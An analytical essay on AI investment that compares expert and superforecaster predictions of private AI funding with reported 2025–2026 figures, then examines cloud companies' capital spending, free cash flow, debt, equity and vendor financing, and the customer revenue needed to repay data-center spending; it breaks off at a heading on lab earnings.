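The question could instead use corporate investment, which includes public offerings, but that figure also rises and falls with acquisitions. The total would also depend on whether Quid's keyword search picks up SpaceX, a rocket company that owns an AI lab. SpaceX's $75 billion IPO equals 13 percent of all corporate investment in 2025.

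A better question would set a list of companies in advance and count everything they raise from outsiders through private rounds, public share sales or debt. Somebody would have to compile that figure from company filings, and a fixed list would miss labs founded later. An easier fix would be to keep the private series and add the IPO proceeds of any company that was in it the year before. This would restore Anthropic's $81.3 billion to the 2026 total but miss whatever Anthropic raises from the stock market in 2027.

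### What the expert panel expected

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to forecast private investment in AI for 2027, the first full year after these listings. The panel's 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. FRI also surveyed 60 superforecasters (people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

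FRI asked how many billions of US dollars global private investment in AI would total in 2027 and in 2030. It gave a baseline of about $130 billion for 2024 and said it would use Our World in Data's figures to settle the question. If no credible figure appears, FRI will make its own estimate with help from at least three experts.

The question did not mention inflation, but Our World in Data converts Stanford HAI's figures into 2021 dollars. The baseline is low because the $151.5 billion that Stanford HAI reports for 2024 is worth about $130 billion in 2021 dollars. Some respondents may have answered in 2027 or 2030 dollars because the question did not specify a base year. If Our World in Data moves to a later base year before 2030, the official answer will rise even if investment has not changed.

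| Group and year | Median forecast ($ billions) | Middle half of the group's central forecasts | Typical respondent's own 50 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2027 | 200 | 169–268 | 150–260 |
| Experts, 2030 | 260 | 196–400 | 175–400 |
| Public, 2027 | 160 | 138–210 | 139–183 |
| Public, 2030 | 183 | 150–300 | 155–220 |

The third column measures disagreement between people, and the last one measures how unsure a typical person was. Superforecasters gave answers close to the experts'. One in ten experts had a central forecast above $750 billion for 2030.

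Stanford HAI reports investment of $344.7 billion in 2025, or about $290 billion in 2021 dollars. That is 45 percent above the median expert's forecast for 2027 and more than 10 percent above the forecast for 2030. The typical expert saw only a one-in-four chance that investment in 2027 would exceed $260 billion, a level it had already passed in 2025. If the forecasts were in current dollars, the gap would be larger, because they would have to be compared with $344.7 billion.

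The panel's forecasts are for 2027 and 2030, so none has been proven wrong yet. But if investment in 2026 comes to $718 billion, or roughly $590 billion in 2021 dollars, it would have to fall by two-thirds in 2027 to match the median forecast for that year.

The $130 billion baseline was out of date, which probably explains part of the miss. The panel answered around September 2025, and CB Insights counted about $177 billion of AI funding in the first nine months of that year. That was already more than Stanford HAI's total for all of 2024, even though CB Insights' count for the whole of 2025 turned out much lower than Stanford HAI's.

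The experts' medians imply growth of about 15 percent a year from 2024 to 2027 and 9 percent a year from 2027 to 2030, adjusted for inflation. This calculation is rough, because the two medians may come from different experts. The second rate counts as flattening under the 10 percent rule, but in current dollars, with inflation at 2.5 percent, it is about 12 percent, which counts as slowing.

The panel expected somewhat faster growth when FRI asked about data center capacity instead of private investment in AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the total capacity of the world's largest data centers (those with a capacity of 100 megawatts) to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts at the end of 2030, about 17 percent a year. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts and the public 83.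 The median expert expected private investment in AI to grow about 12 percent a year over the same period. Both forecasts could be right, since cloud companies can pay for data centers from their own profits and many large data centers also do work unrelated to AI.

Respondents with high forecasts mostly extended the past trend. One did so in two ways. Adding the same number of dollars each year gave $242 billion for 2027 and $355 billion for 2030, while growing by the same percentage each year gave $360 billion and $997 billion. Even the second projection, which grows about 40 percent a year, implies only about $183 billion for the first year, 2025, more than $100 billion below the actual figure.

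Another respondent relied on a 2023 forecast by the bank Goldman Sachs. It had been too high for 2023 ($110 billion against an actual $93 billion) and almost exact for 2024 ($132 billion against $130 billion). But its projection for 2025, $158 billion, was little more than half of the actual figure.

Among the others with high forecasts, one wrote that a trillion dollars is small compared with all the assets investors hold, and several noted that most companies had barely begun to use AI. Some expected start-ups to stay private longer because private money was easy to get. That held in 2025, but the listings of Anthropic and SpaceX now count against that expectation.

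Many respondents with low forecasts thought AI was a bubble like the dot-com bubble of 2000, or that businesses were adopting it too slowly to justify the spending. One used the 14 US recessions since the one that began in 1929 to calculate a 33 percent chance of another by 2027 and a 61 percent chance by 2030. This is a reasonable way to get a base rate for recessions, but recessions are a weak guide to AI investment. Private investment in AI grew 27 percent in 2020, a recession year, and fell 22 percent in 2022, when the US was not in recession.

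The low forecast that has held up best assumed that companies would change how they raise money, rather than that enthusiasm would fade. The respondent expected leading companies to merge, mature or turn to other sources of funding, and some to lose the AI label as their products became ordinary software. None of this held down total private investment in 2025. But the public listings of 2026 fit the respondent's description, and they could bring the 2027 figure closer to the panel's forecasts than spending on AI would justify.

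### Older questions about investment

In a similar earlier question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed* (2023), 81 people estimated the chance that corporate investment in AI would reach $300 billion in 2023. Their final combined forecast was 24 percent, and the answer was no. The forecast leaned the right way, but a single outcome cannot show whether 24 percent was the right probability.

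The background note to that question gave corporate investment in 2021 as $176.47 billion, from the 2022 edition of Stanford's index. The 2026 edition gives $360.7 billion for the same year. The $300 billion threshold was therefore 70 percent above the 2021 figure available to forecasters, but it is 17 percent below the figure in the 2026 edition. The organizers protected the question from later revisions by specifying the 2023 figure "as first published". For a question about growth, it is safer to take both years from the same edition, so that a revision affects both figures.

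Users of another forecasting site, Metaculus, have predicted an index as well as dollar amounts. In *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, Anthony (2018) asked for the value at the end of 2021 of an index of "AI winter", a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse. The 79 forecasters' combined estimate was −0.632, and the result was −0.5. Few readers will know how much the index usually moves, so this error is harder to judge than an error in dollars would be.

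Metaculus' *What will be total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies* (2022) avoids the ambiguity in FRI's question by specifying 2021 dollars in its title. A sidebar on Anthony's page shows that in November 2025, after 74 people had taken part, the forecasts were $634 billion for 2025 and $1.89 trillion for 2032. The 2025 forecast was too high by either of Stanford HAI's measures, since in 2021 dollars corporate investment that year was about $490 billion and private investment about $290 billion. It was too high even though the year was almost over, but some users may have made their forecasts much earlier and never updated them.

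The same sidebar has a question about compute itself, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The combined forecast for the start of 2028 was 64.8 million, with a range from 33.5 million to 108 million. Only three people had answered, although this question bears most directly on AI capabilities.

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in an earlier FRI project, a four-month tournament about catastrophic risks. Among other things, they predicted how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar, writing with FRI, converted the predictions into yearly growth rates and compared them with those that Epoch, a research group, had extrapolated from historical trends.

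| Forecasters | Yearly growth in training spending | Growth over six years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4–11% | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
| Experts | 5.7–19.5% | 1.4 to 2.9 times |
| Epoch | 34–91.4% | 5.8 to 49 times |

The ranges do not overlap, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The tournament's rates are averages over the 26 years from 2024 to 2050, so they allow for fast growth at first and almost none later. Epoch's higher rate could not last that long. Starting from $60 million in 2024, the largest training run would cost more than $1,000 trillion in 2050, around ten times what the world now produces in a year. Epoch also had access to research published after the tournament closed.

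The participants' reasons resemble those that LEAP's respondents gave three years later. Those who expected little growth noted that the cost of the largest training runs seemed stuck at around $10 million. They also mentioned budget cuts at Meta and Google, a shortage of training data, and cheaper computing that would let companies do more without spending more. Those who expected faster growth cited competition between rich companies, rivalry between the United States and China, and the money that better AI products would earn.

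### Whether the errors lean one way

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI systems can do. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have since been settled. Three of them concerned language models' scores on the standard tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the results that models reached, while superforecasters had assigned 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent.

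Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that forecasts of the following years were also mostly too low. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to LEAP, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94 percent by September.

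Forecasts of revenue, which is closer to investment, show a similar pattern. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of the leading labs at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he thinks it may be too high. Forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

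Counting each underestimate separately exaggerates the evidence that forecasters are biased. From 2024 on, AI improved faster than most people expected, which pushed up test scores, revenue and investment together. If the errors of *n* forecasts all have a correlation of *r* with one another, the forecasts carry as much information about bias as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For example, ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasts. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but it is surely high.

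The period matters too, because all of Todd's 18 months fall within a boom. In the four years to the end of 2021, private investment grew 54 percent a year on average. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted $346 billion for 2023. The actual figure was $104.3 billion, and even in 2025 investment was just short of $346 billion. Anyone who scored forecasts in early 2024 could have concluded that forecasters' usual mistake was to predict too much AI investment.

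That slump is also a reason not to apply the lesson from forecasting capabilities to forecasting investment. ChatGPT came out in the middle of it, so AI was improving quickly while investors were pulling back. Capabilities rarely get worse from year to year, so a forecaster who always guesses a little high on a test score will seldom be badly wrong. But investment can drop by a fifth in a year because of interest rates or because a lab has gone public.

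Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd writes that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the two errors behind his low forecasts, and that he did better afterwards. LEAP's experts started from $130 billion, but a forecaster in December 2026 starts from roughly $590 billion in the same dollars. The experts' median for 2030 implied growth of 12 percent a year, which was much too cautious from $130 billion. The same rate applied to $590 billion gives about $660 billion for 2027, more than twice the total if investment fell back to its 2025 level.

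## Whether the money can be raised

The large cloud companies build most of the data centers that the labs rent, so their accounts are the first place to check whether growth on that scale can be funded. Operating cash flow is the cash a business takes in from customers minus what it pays for wages, supplies, interest and taxes. Subtracting capital expenditure leaves free cash flow. A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. By autumn 2026, four of the five large American cloud companies had negative free cash flow.

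### What the cloud companies spend and earn

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Oracle is smaller, but its spending is growing faster.

| Capital expenditure ($ billions) | 2024 | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 | Latest guidance for 2026 |
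|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78 | 128 | about 172 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 132 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | about 120 | about 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 86 | 135–145 |
| Four together | 246 | 409 | about 510 | 720–740 |
| Oracle, fiscal years starting in June | 21.2 | 55.7 | 28.5 (June to August) | 90–95 |

The 2024 and 2025 figures for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta come from their earnings reports. D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026) gives Amazon's 2025 figure and its guidance. Its nine-month figure follows from the yearly cash flows in Amazon (2026) and the $89.9 billion that CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* gives for the first nine months of 2025. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026), which leaves about $120 billion for the first nine months.

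Oracle's fiscal year runs from June to May. Fortune (2026) gives Oracle's spending for the year to May 2025, SiliconANGLE (2026) for the year to May 2026, and 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) for the following quarter.

The four largest spenders raised their combined capital expenditure by about 66 percent in 2025 and, at the midpoint of their guidance, will raise it by 78 percent in 2026. Amazon's guidance looks low because it leaves only about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, while Fitzgerald puts third-quarter spending, including leased equipment, at $78.7 billion. Amazon and Alphabet have announced higher spending for 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will reach a trillion dollars.

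The next table compares this spending with the cash that the businesses bring in.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow ($ billions) | Free cash flow ($ billions) | Capital expenditure per dollar of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | 168.3 | −42.4 | $1.25 |
| Oracle | June to August 2026 | 23.1 | −5.4 | $1.23 |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | 42.3 | −9.1 | $1.21 |
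| Meta | July to September 2026 | 32.8 | −2.1 | $1.06 |
| Microsoft | July to September 2026 | – | +18.6 | less than $1 |

The figures for Meta and Microsoft come from Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), which puts Amazon's free cash flow in the third quarter alone at minus $33.5 billion. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest spenders still had a combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion over 12 months, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier.

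Amazon reported free cash flow of $38.2 billion in 2024 and $11.2 billion in 2025. By March 2026 the 12-month figure was down to $1.2 billion. It fell because spending rose much faster than operating cash flow, which grew 29 percent in the year to September 2026.

Alphabet's deficit is partly temporary. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) shows that changes in items such as inventory and unpaid customer bills used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter. Alphabet was stocking its own AI chips, which it now sells to other companies, and it paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine. Without the $17.4 billion outflow, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. But free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, and Alphabet plans to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the next quarter, up from $51.4 billion.

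Oracle's position is weaker than it appears in the table. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings* puts the company's capital expenditure for the quarter at $18 billion after subtracting customers' prepayments, so those prepayments came to about $10 billion. Without them, Oracle's operations would have brought in about $13 billion, less than half of its total capital expenditure. For the year to May 2026, Oracle reported operating cash flow of $32.0 billion and free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion.

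Microsoft is the exception, partly because outside suppliers delivered some data center capacity late, so it spent $45.2 billion in the quarter instead of the planned $50 billion or so. Investors noticed what The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) calls a widening financial divide between the companies. Microsoft's shares rose after its results, while Alphabet's fell 12.6 percent, their largest one-day drop since the company went public.

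None of this forces the companies to cut spending immediately. The rating agency S&P expects these five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to Yicai. Stopping early would also be hard. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's disclosure of $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026.

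### The shift from cash to debt

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, described this change in January 2026, before most of it had happened. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) argued that AI investment had become too large for the companies to fund from their own cash flow and that debt would have to fill the gap. The five large cloud companies started with an advantage because they had long carried less debt relative to their assets than other American firms.

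Aldasoro and colleagues expected companies to prefer debt to new shares. A loan spreads the cost of a data center over its life, whereas a share sale gives up part of the company, and investors can lose interest in AI shares within weeks. This part of the forecast now looks wrong, because between June and November 2026 SpaceX and Anthropic raised $156 billion by listing, and Oracle and Alphabet also sold new shares.

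Aldasoro and colleagues were mainly concerned about a mismatch between loans and share prices. They compared private loans to AI companies with private loans to other companies and found almost the same terms. AI borrowers paid 6.2 percentage points above a short-term benchmark rate, and others paid 6.1. AI loans ran for 4.7 years and other loans for 4.8, and collateral backed 46 percent of AI loans and 48 percent of the others. So lenders treated AI companies as average risks while the stock market priced them for exceptional profits. The economists conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits.

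A third possible explanation is that a risky company can have both a high share price and an ordinary loan rate, because shareholders gain without limit if it succeeds, while a lender gets back only the loan and the interest. Also, the loan data cover borrowers that PitchBook labels as AI, "big data" or cloud technology, many of them small software firms, while the companies with the highest share prices are much larger.

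Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the danger to the wider economy was moderate. Investment in data centers and chip factories was around 1 percent of US output, about half as large as the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. They warned that some companies were moving debt into separate entities, which makes the leverage harder to see but does not remove it.

### Where outside money comes from

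The cheapest large source of money is investment-grade bonds, which are issued by borrowers that rating agencies consider likely to repay. Pension funds and insurers buy them in large amounts. In autumn 2025 Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds, Meta $30 billion and Amazon $15 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. The total was more than four times its cash deficit for that quarter, so it was raising money well ahead of its needs.

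This source would shrink if agencies cut the companies' ratings, since many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt. It could also shrink even if ratings held, because funds limit how much they lend to any one borrower. Oracle is likely to reach such limits first. It had $125 billion of debt in August 2026, about 2.7 times its operating cash flow over the previous year, and a lower credit rating than its main rivals. According to *Oracle* (Chowdhry, 2026), the company raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity in the year to May 2026 and then planned to raise $40 billion more. From the start of 2026 to September 10, its shares fell about 22 percent, while the S&P 500 rose about 11 percent.

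Higher interest rates would directly cost the strongest borrowers little relative to their cash flow. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September 2026, and the yield on ten-year government bonds stood at 5.27 percent, Huxiu reported. The Fed then left rates unchanged in October, according to a Fortune headline shown beside the article *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). If the four largest spenders borrowed $700 billion, each extra percentage point of interest would cost them $7 billion a year, or about 1 percent of their operating cash flow. For Oracle, an extra point on its existing debt would eventually cost $1.25 billion a year, around 7 percent of its recent profit. High rates do more damage indirectly, by drawing money into safer assets, as they did in 2022.

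A rate rise affects private credit sooner. Private credit consists of loans that investment funds negotiate directly with a borrower and usually keep until they are repaid. The interest typically moves with a short-term benchmark, so an increase by the Fed raises existing borrowers' interest payments within months. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds made more than $40 billion of new loans to AI-related companies in 2025, and that the outstanding total passed $200 billion. They estimate that it could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

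That estimate may be low. It assumes yearly spending on US data centers will rise by $100 billion to $225 billion over five years, but the four largest spenders are on course to raise their worldwide capital expenditure by about $320 billion in 2026 alone. The funds also have room to lend more, since AI made up only about 5 percent of the average fund's loans. A few large defaults could still end the growth, because the funds depend on pension funds and insurers for new money.

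Some of this credit goes to separate companies set up to own a data center. Meta has two such projects, in Louisiana and Texas, which are together expected to cost $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Meta pays 20 percent and outside investors supply the other $33 billion or so. Meta will rent the buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl announced the Louisiana venture in October 2025 at an estimated cost of $27 billion.

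The arrangement keeps most of the construction cost out of Meta's capital expenditure, so a forecaster who looks only at that series will miss it. The outside investors would stop funding such ventures if they doubted that Meta would renew its leases, or if a half-empty data center elsewhere sold for much less than it cost.

Smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI have no large business to borrow against, so they often pledge their chips. CoreWeave, the best known of them, borrowed $2.6 billion this way in July 2025. Suppose a lender advances $70 million against $100 million of chips and the borrower repays $14 million a year. After two years the debt is $42 million. If the chips have lost 40 percent of their value, the lender could still sell them for $60 million. If they have lost 60 percent, a sale would bring only $40 million, and the lender would take a loss if the borrower failed.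 Lenders would therefore stop making these loans if a new generation of chips made the old ones hard to rent out.

So far, old chips have kept their value. Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said that when chip rentals expired between June and August 2026, the same customers renewed them or other customers took them over, at prices 20 percent higher, according to Wallstreetcn's *甲骨文电话会* (2026). Most of those chips were at least four years old. Magouyrk has an interest in saying so, and the prices reflect a shortage that may not last.

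The specialists have also turned to convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for shares. Huxiu lists $5.75 billion from Nebius, $3.7 billion from CoreWeave and $3.36 billion from Nscale in 2026, plus a $926 million loan to Lambda. Investors accept lower interest on a convertible bond because they expect the share price to rise, so a fall in AI shares would make new convertible bonds expensive or impossible for these companies to sell.

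State investment funds, also called sovereign funds, mostly invest in deals arranged by others. A group that includes the Emirati fund MGX agreed in October 2025 to buy the data center operator Aligned for $40 billion, though that money goes to Aligned's previous owners. Singapore's GIC was one of the lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion round in early 2026. Few funds publish how much they invest in AI, and adding their contributions to funding round totals would count the same money twice. The Gulf funds depend on oil income. Huxiu notes that oil was expensive in autumn 2026, which helps the funds as long as their countries can export it. War, falling oil prices or budget needs at home could reduce what they invest abroad.

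The stock market grew more than any other source of funding. The main AI listing in 2025, CoreWeave's, raised $1.5 billion. In 2026 Oracle completed a $20 billion share sale. Together with Alphabet's new shares and the SpaceX and Anthropic listings, that makes about $189 billion. But investors can quickly stop buying new shares. SpaceX's shares rose after its listing, fell below the offer price and then recovered, Huxiu reports. If Anthropic's shares stayed below their offer price, OpenAI would find it harder to list in 2027.

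Oracle is also getting customers to cover some of its building costs. Verdict reports that customers had agreed to prepay for or supply chips worth $75 billion. Partly for this reason, Oracle expects to pay no more than $70 billion of the $90 billion to $95 billion in spending it plans for the year to May 2027. But the customers then have to find the cash, and if the customer is a lab, much of it comes from the lab's investors.

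### Vendor financing

Sometimes the investor is also the supplier, an arrangement called vendor financing. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is a good example because Amazon's accounts show several of the steps.

1. Amazon pays cash for new Anthropic shares. According to Huxiu, it led a $5 billion part of the $65 billion round in May 2026, and Google led a $10 billion part.
2. Anthropic rents computers from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, under a long-term contract. Huxiu describes such contracts as the main reason cloud companies invest in labs.
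3. Anthropic pays the rent partly with its investors' money. If Amazon supplied the full $5 billion and Anthropic spent all of it at AWS, Amazon would book $5 billion of revenue. At AWS's profit margin in the third quarter of 2026, about 39 percent, that would add $1.9 billion to operating profit.
4. Amazon buys chips to serve Anthropic and other customers.
5. When new investors pay a higher price for Anthropic's shares, Amazon marks up its own stake. In the first quarter of 2026 it booked a pretax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic, and its total net income was $30.3 billion.

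In this example, Amazon's $5 billion has returned to Amazon as revenue, and no outside customer has paid anything. Critics argue that such loops inflate demand. The supplier's sales look strong because it funded them, those sales raise its share price, and the higher price makes its next investment easier. Aldasoro and colleagues list circular financing among the risks to lenders. Losses can also spread through these loops. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on shares it held. *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026) attributes the loss to its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic.

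The defense of this circular funding is that the supplier shares the customer's risk, and the customer has real users. Amazon would lose its stake if Anthropic failed, so it has a reason to check that people want Anthropic's products. Some of the money also comes from outside the loop. Amazon reports that the 500 largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as they did a year earlier.

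AWS's revenue was about $13 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or $52 billion at a yearly rate. Even if Anthropic spent the whole $5 billion at AWS within a year, that would account for only about a tenth of the growth. But Anthropic can also spend other investors' money at AWS, so the share of AWS's growth that depends on investors could be much larger.

The chip maker Nvidia is more exposed. It invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026, and Huxiu lists stakes of $30 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion in Anthropic and $2 billion in xAI. This vendor financing depends on the supplier's profits, so it would stop when customers needed it most.

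Private investment in AI now relies heavily on such suppliers. In 2025 US venture funds raised less than a third of what US AI companies took in. According to PitchBook figures in Huxiu, rounds with a corporate investor made up 87.9 percent of US venture investment in AI. That figure probably counts whole rounds, including other investors' money, as KPMG's total for corporate investors does. But anyone forecasting private investment still has to consider whether Amazon and Alphabet will keep buying stakes while their free cash flow is negative.

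### Nvidia's results as a check

Capital expenditure figures come from the buyers, while Nvidia's sales show whether the equipment is arriving. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centers accounted for about 93 percent of the revenue, or $108 billion.

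These sales fit the cloud companies' reports. Alphabet puts about 65 percent of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, and Microsoft spends about 75 percent of its capital expenditure on short-lived equipment, mainly chips, according to Cailian Press's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). If 70 percent was typical of the four largest spenders, they bought about $147 billion of equipment in the third quarter. Nvidia's $108 billion is plausible next to that total, since Amazon and Alphabet also use their own chips and Nvidia has many other customers.

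A fall in Nvidia's data center revenue would be an early warning of weaker investment, unless a parts shortage or competition from a rival's chips caused it. Strong revenue is less informative, because it confirms only that customers are paying for chips today, and some of them are paying with money from Nvidia.

### How many years of growth the money could fund

A forecaster can turn these amounts into a simple test. Let *C* be capital expenditure now, *F* operating cash flow now, *g* the yearly growth of spending and *h* the yearly growth of cash flow. The amount that companies must find elsewhere in year *t* is

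*C*(1 + *g*)^*t* − *F*(1 + *h*)^*t*.

For the four largest spenders, *C* is about $730 billion in 2026. *F* is roughly $700 billion, which is their free cash flow over the latest 12 months plus capital expenditure of about $640 billion. This estimate is slightly high, because capital expenditure includes some leased equipment the companies have not yet paid for, and they also pay dividends. Amazon's operating cash flow recently grew 29 percent a year and Alphabet's 13 percent, so 20 percent is a reasonable value for *h*.

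| Growth of spending per year | Gap in 2027 ($ billions) | Gap in 2028 ($ billions) | Total over two years ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 43 | 79 |
| 40% | 182 | 423 | 605 |
| 80%, about the rate of 2026 | 474 | 1,357 | 1,831 |

The next table treats each source as a fixed sum and counts the full years after 2026 that it could cover. The sum for shares is another $189 billion, the same amount as in 2026. The sum for private credit is $400 billion, the increase from today's $200 billion to the top of the range in Aldasoro and colleagues. For bonds, the table assumes that lenders would accept new debt equal to one year of operating cash flow. This would still leave the four companies well below Oracle's ratio unless they already have a lot of debt.

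| Source | Amount ($ billions) | Years at 20% growth | Years at 40% growth | Years at 80% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow alone | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share sales | 189 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Private credit | 400 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Investment-grade bonds | 700 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| All of these together | 1,289 | 11 | 2 | 1 |

The outside money in Meta's two ventures, about $33 billion, would not cover the gap for even one year at 20 percent growth, and the chip-backed loans are even smaller. Sovereign funds have no separate row because their money is already counted in the share sales and private credit. The test also favors the cloud companies in one respect, because it leaves out competition for the same money from the labs, Oracle and the specialist cloud companies.

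Investment could therefore keep growing 80 percent a year through 2027, but not through 2028 unless investors supplied far more than they ever have. Growth of 40 percent a year could last through 2028. These dates depend heavily on how fast the companies' own cash flow grows. If it grew 30 percent a year, close to Amazon's recent rate, the same outside money would cover 40 percent investment growth through 2029.

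## Whether revenue can support the spending

Companies can fund data centers with loans and share sales for a few years, but eventually they need enough revenue from customers to repay lenders and give shareholders a return. How much revenue they need depends mainly on how long the equipment stays useful and what return investors want.

### The revenue that $1 trillion of spending needs

A company that spends a sum *K* on equipment has to earn the money back before the equipment becomes worthless, plus a return on whatever it has not yet recovered. The level yearly payment that achieves this is the one a bank charges on a mortgage. With a required return *r* and a life of *L* years, it is

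*K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*L*)).

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on AI data centers. They spend about $700 billion of it on chips, servers and networking, the same 70 percent share assumed above for the largest spenders, and the other $300 billion on buildings and power equipment. The chips last six years, the buildings and power equipment last 20, and investors require a return of 10 percent a year.

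Electricity, staff and repairs cost roughly another $50 billion a year. The figure is rough because estimates differ on how much capacity the money buys. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites construction costs from $10 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. Across that range, electricity alone would cost between $15 billion and $61 billion a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

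The owner of a data center is often not the company that sells AI to the public. A lab that rents the computers also has to pay its researchers, sales staff and investors. In the example, the seller keeps 40 percent of its revenue for these purposes, close to the 42 percent Anthropic had left after paying for compute in the third quarter of 2026. The other 60 percent goes to the data centers, so customers' payments must equal the data centers' income divided by 0.6.

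| Yearly amount for $1 trillion of spending ($ billions) | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for chips and other equipment | 161 | 281 |
| Payment for buildings and power equipment | 35 | 35 |
| Operating costs | 50 | 50 |
| Income the data centers need | 246 | 367 |
| Revenue needed from customers | 410 | 611 |

Halving the life of the chips raises the revenue needed by about 50% rather than doubling it, because buildings and electricity cost the same as before and investors have their money tied up for a shorter time.

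The required return matters less than the life of the chips. If investors wanted only their money back, customers would have to pay $303 billion a year if the chips last six years and $497 billion if they last three. At a return of 15 percent, the amounts would be $472 billion and $674 billion. These figures are for a single batch of spending, so if companies spend another trillion dollars the next year, customers will have to pay for both batches at the same time.

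### How long chips last

The large cloud companies have usually depreciated their servers over five or six years. On $700 billion of equipment, a six-year life means a yearly charge of $117 billion, and a three-year life means $233 billion. The shorter life lowers reported profit by $117 billion a year, although the companies have paid the same cash for the equipment.

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, thinks the assumed lives of AI hardware are too long. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025), he expects AI chips to become obsolete within two or three years, because Nvidia releases a new generation every year and the equipment is hard to use for anything else. He also cites Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008 and who accused AI companies of overstating how long their hardware will last to make profits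 look better.

Few chips physically wear out in three years. An owner keeps an old chip running as long as the rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep, which can be many years. But newer chips may push down the rent on old ones by doing the same work more cheaply. Suppose the $700 billion of chips last six years but their rent falls 30 percent a year. To earn a 10 percent return, their owners would need $300 billion in rent in the first year, more than the $281 billion a year they would need from chips that lasted three years at a steady rent. Both sides could therefore be right, because chips could run for six years and still lose money.

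Oracle's lease renewals showed that rents have not fallen so far, and Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. But both are signs of a shortage, which new supply could end. Wachter and Wachter assume a four-year life. On that assumption, the example above would require revenue of about $510 billion a year.

### What the labs earn

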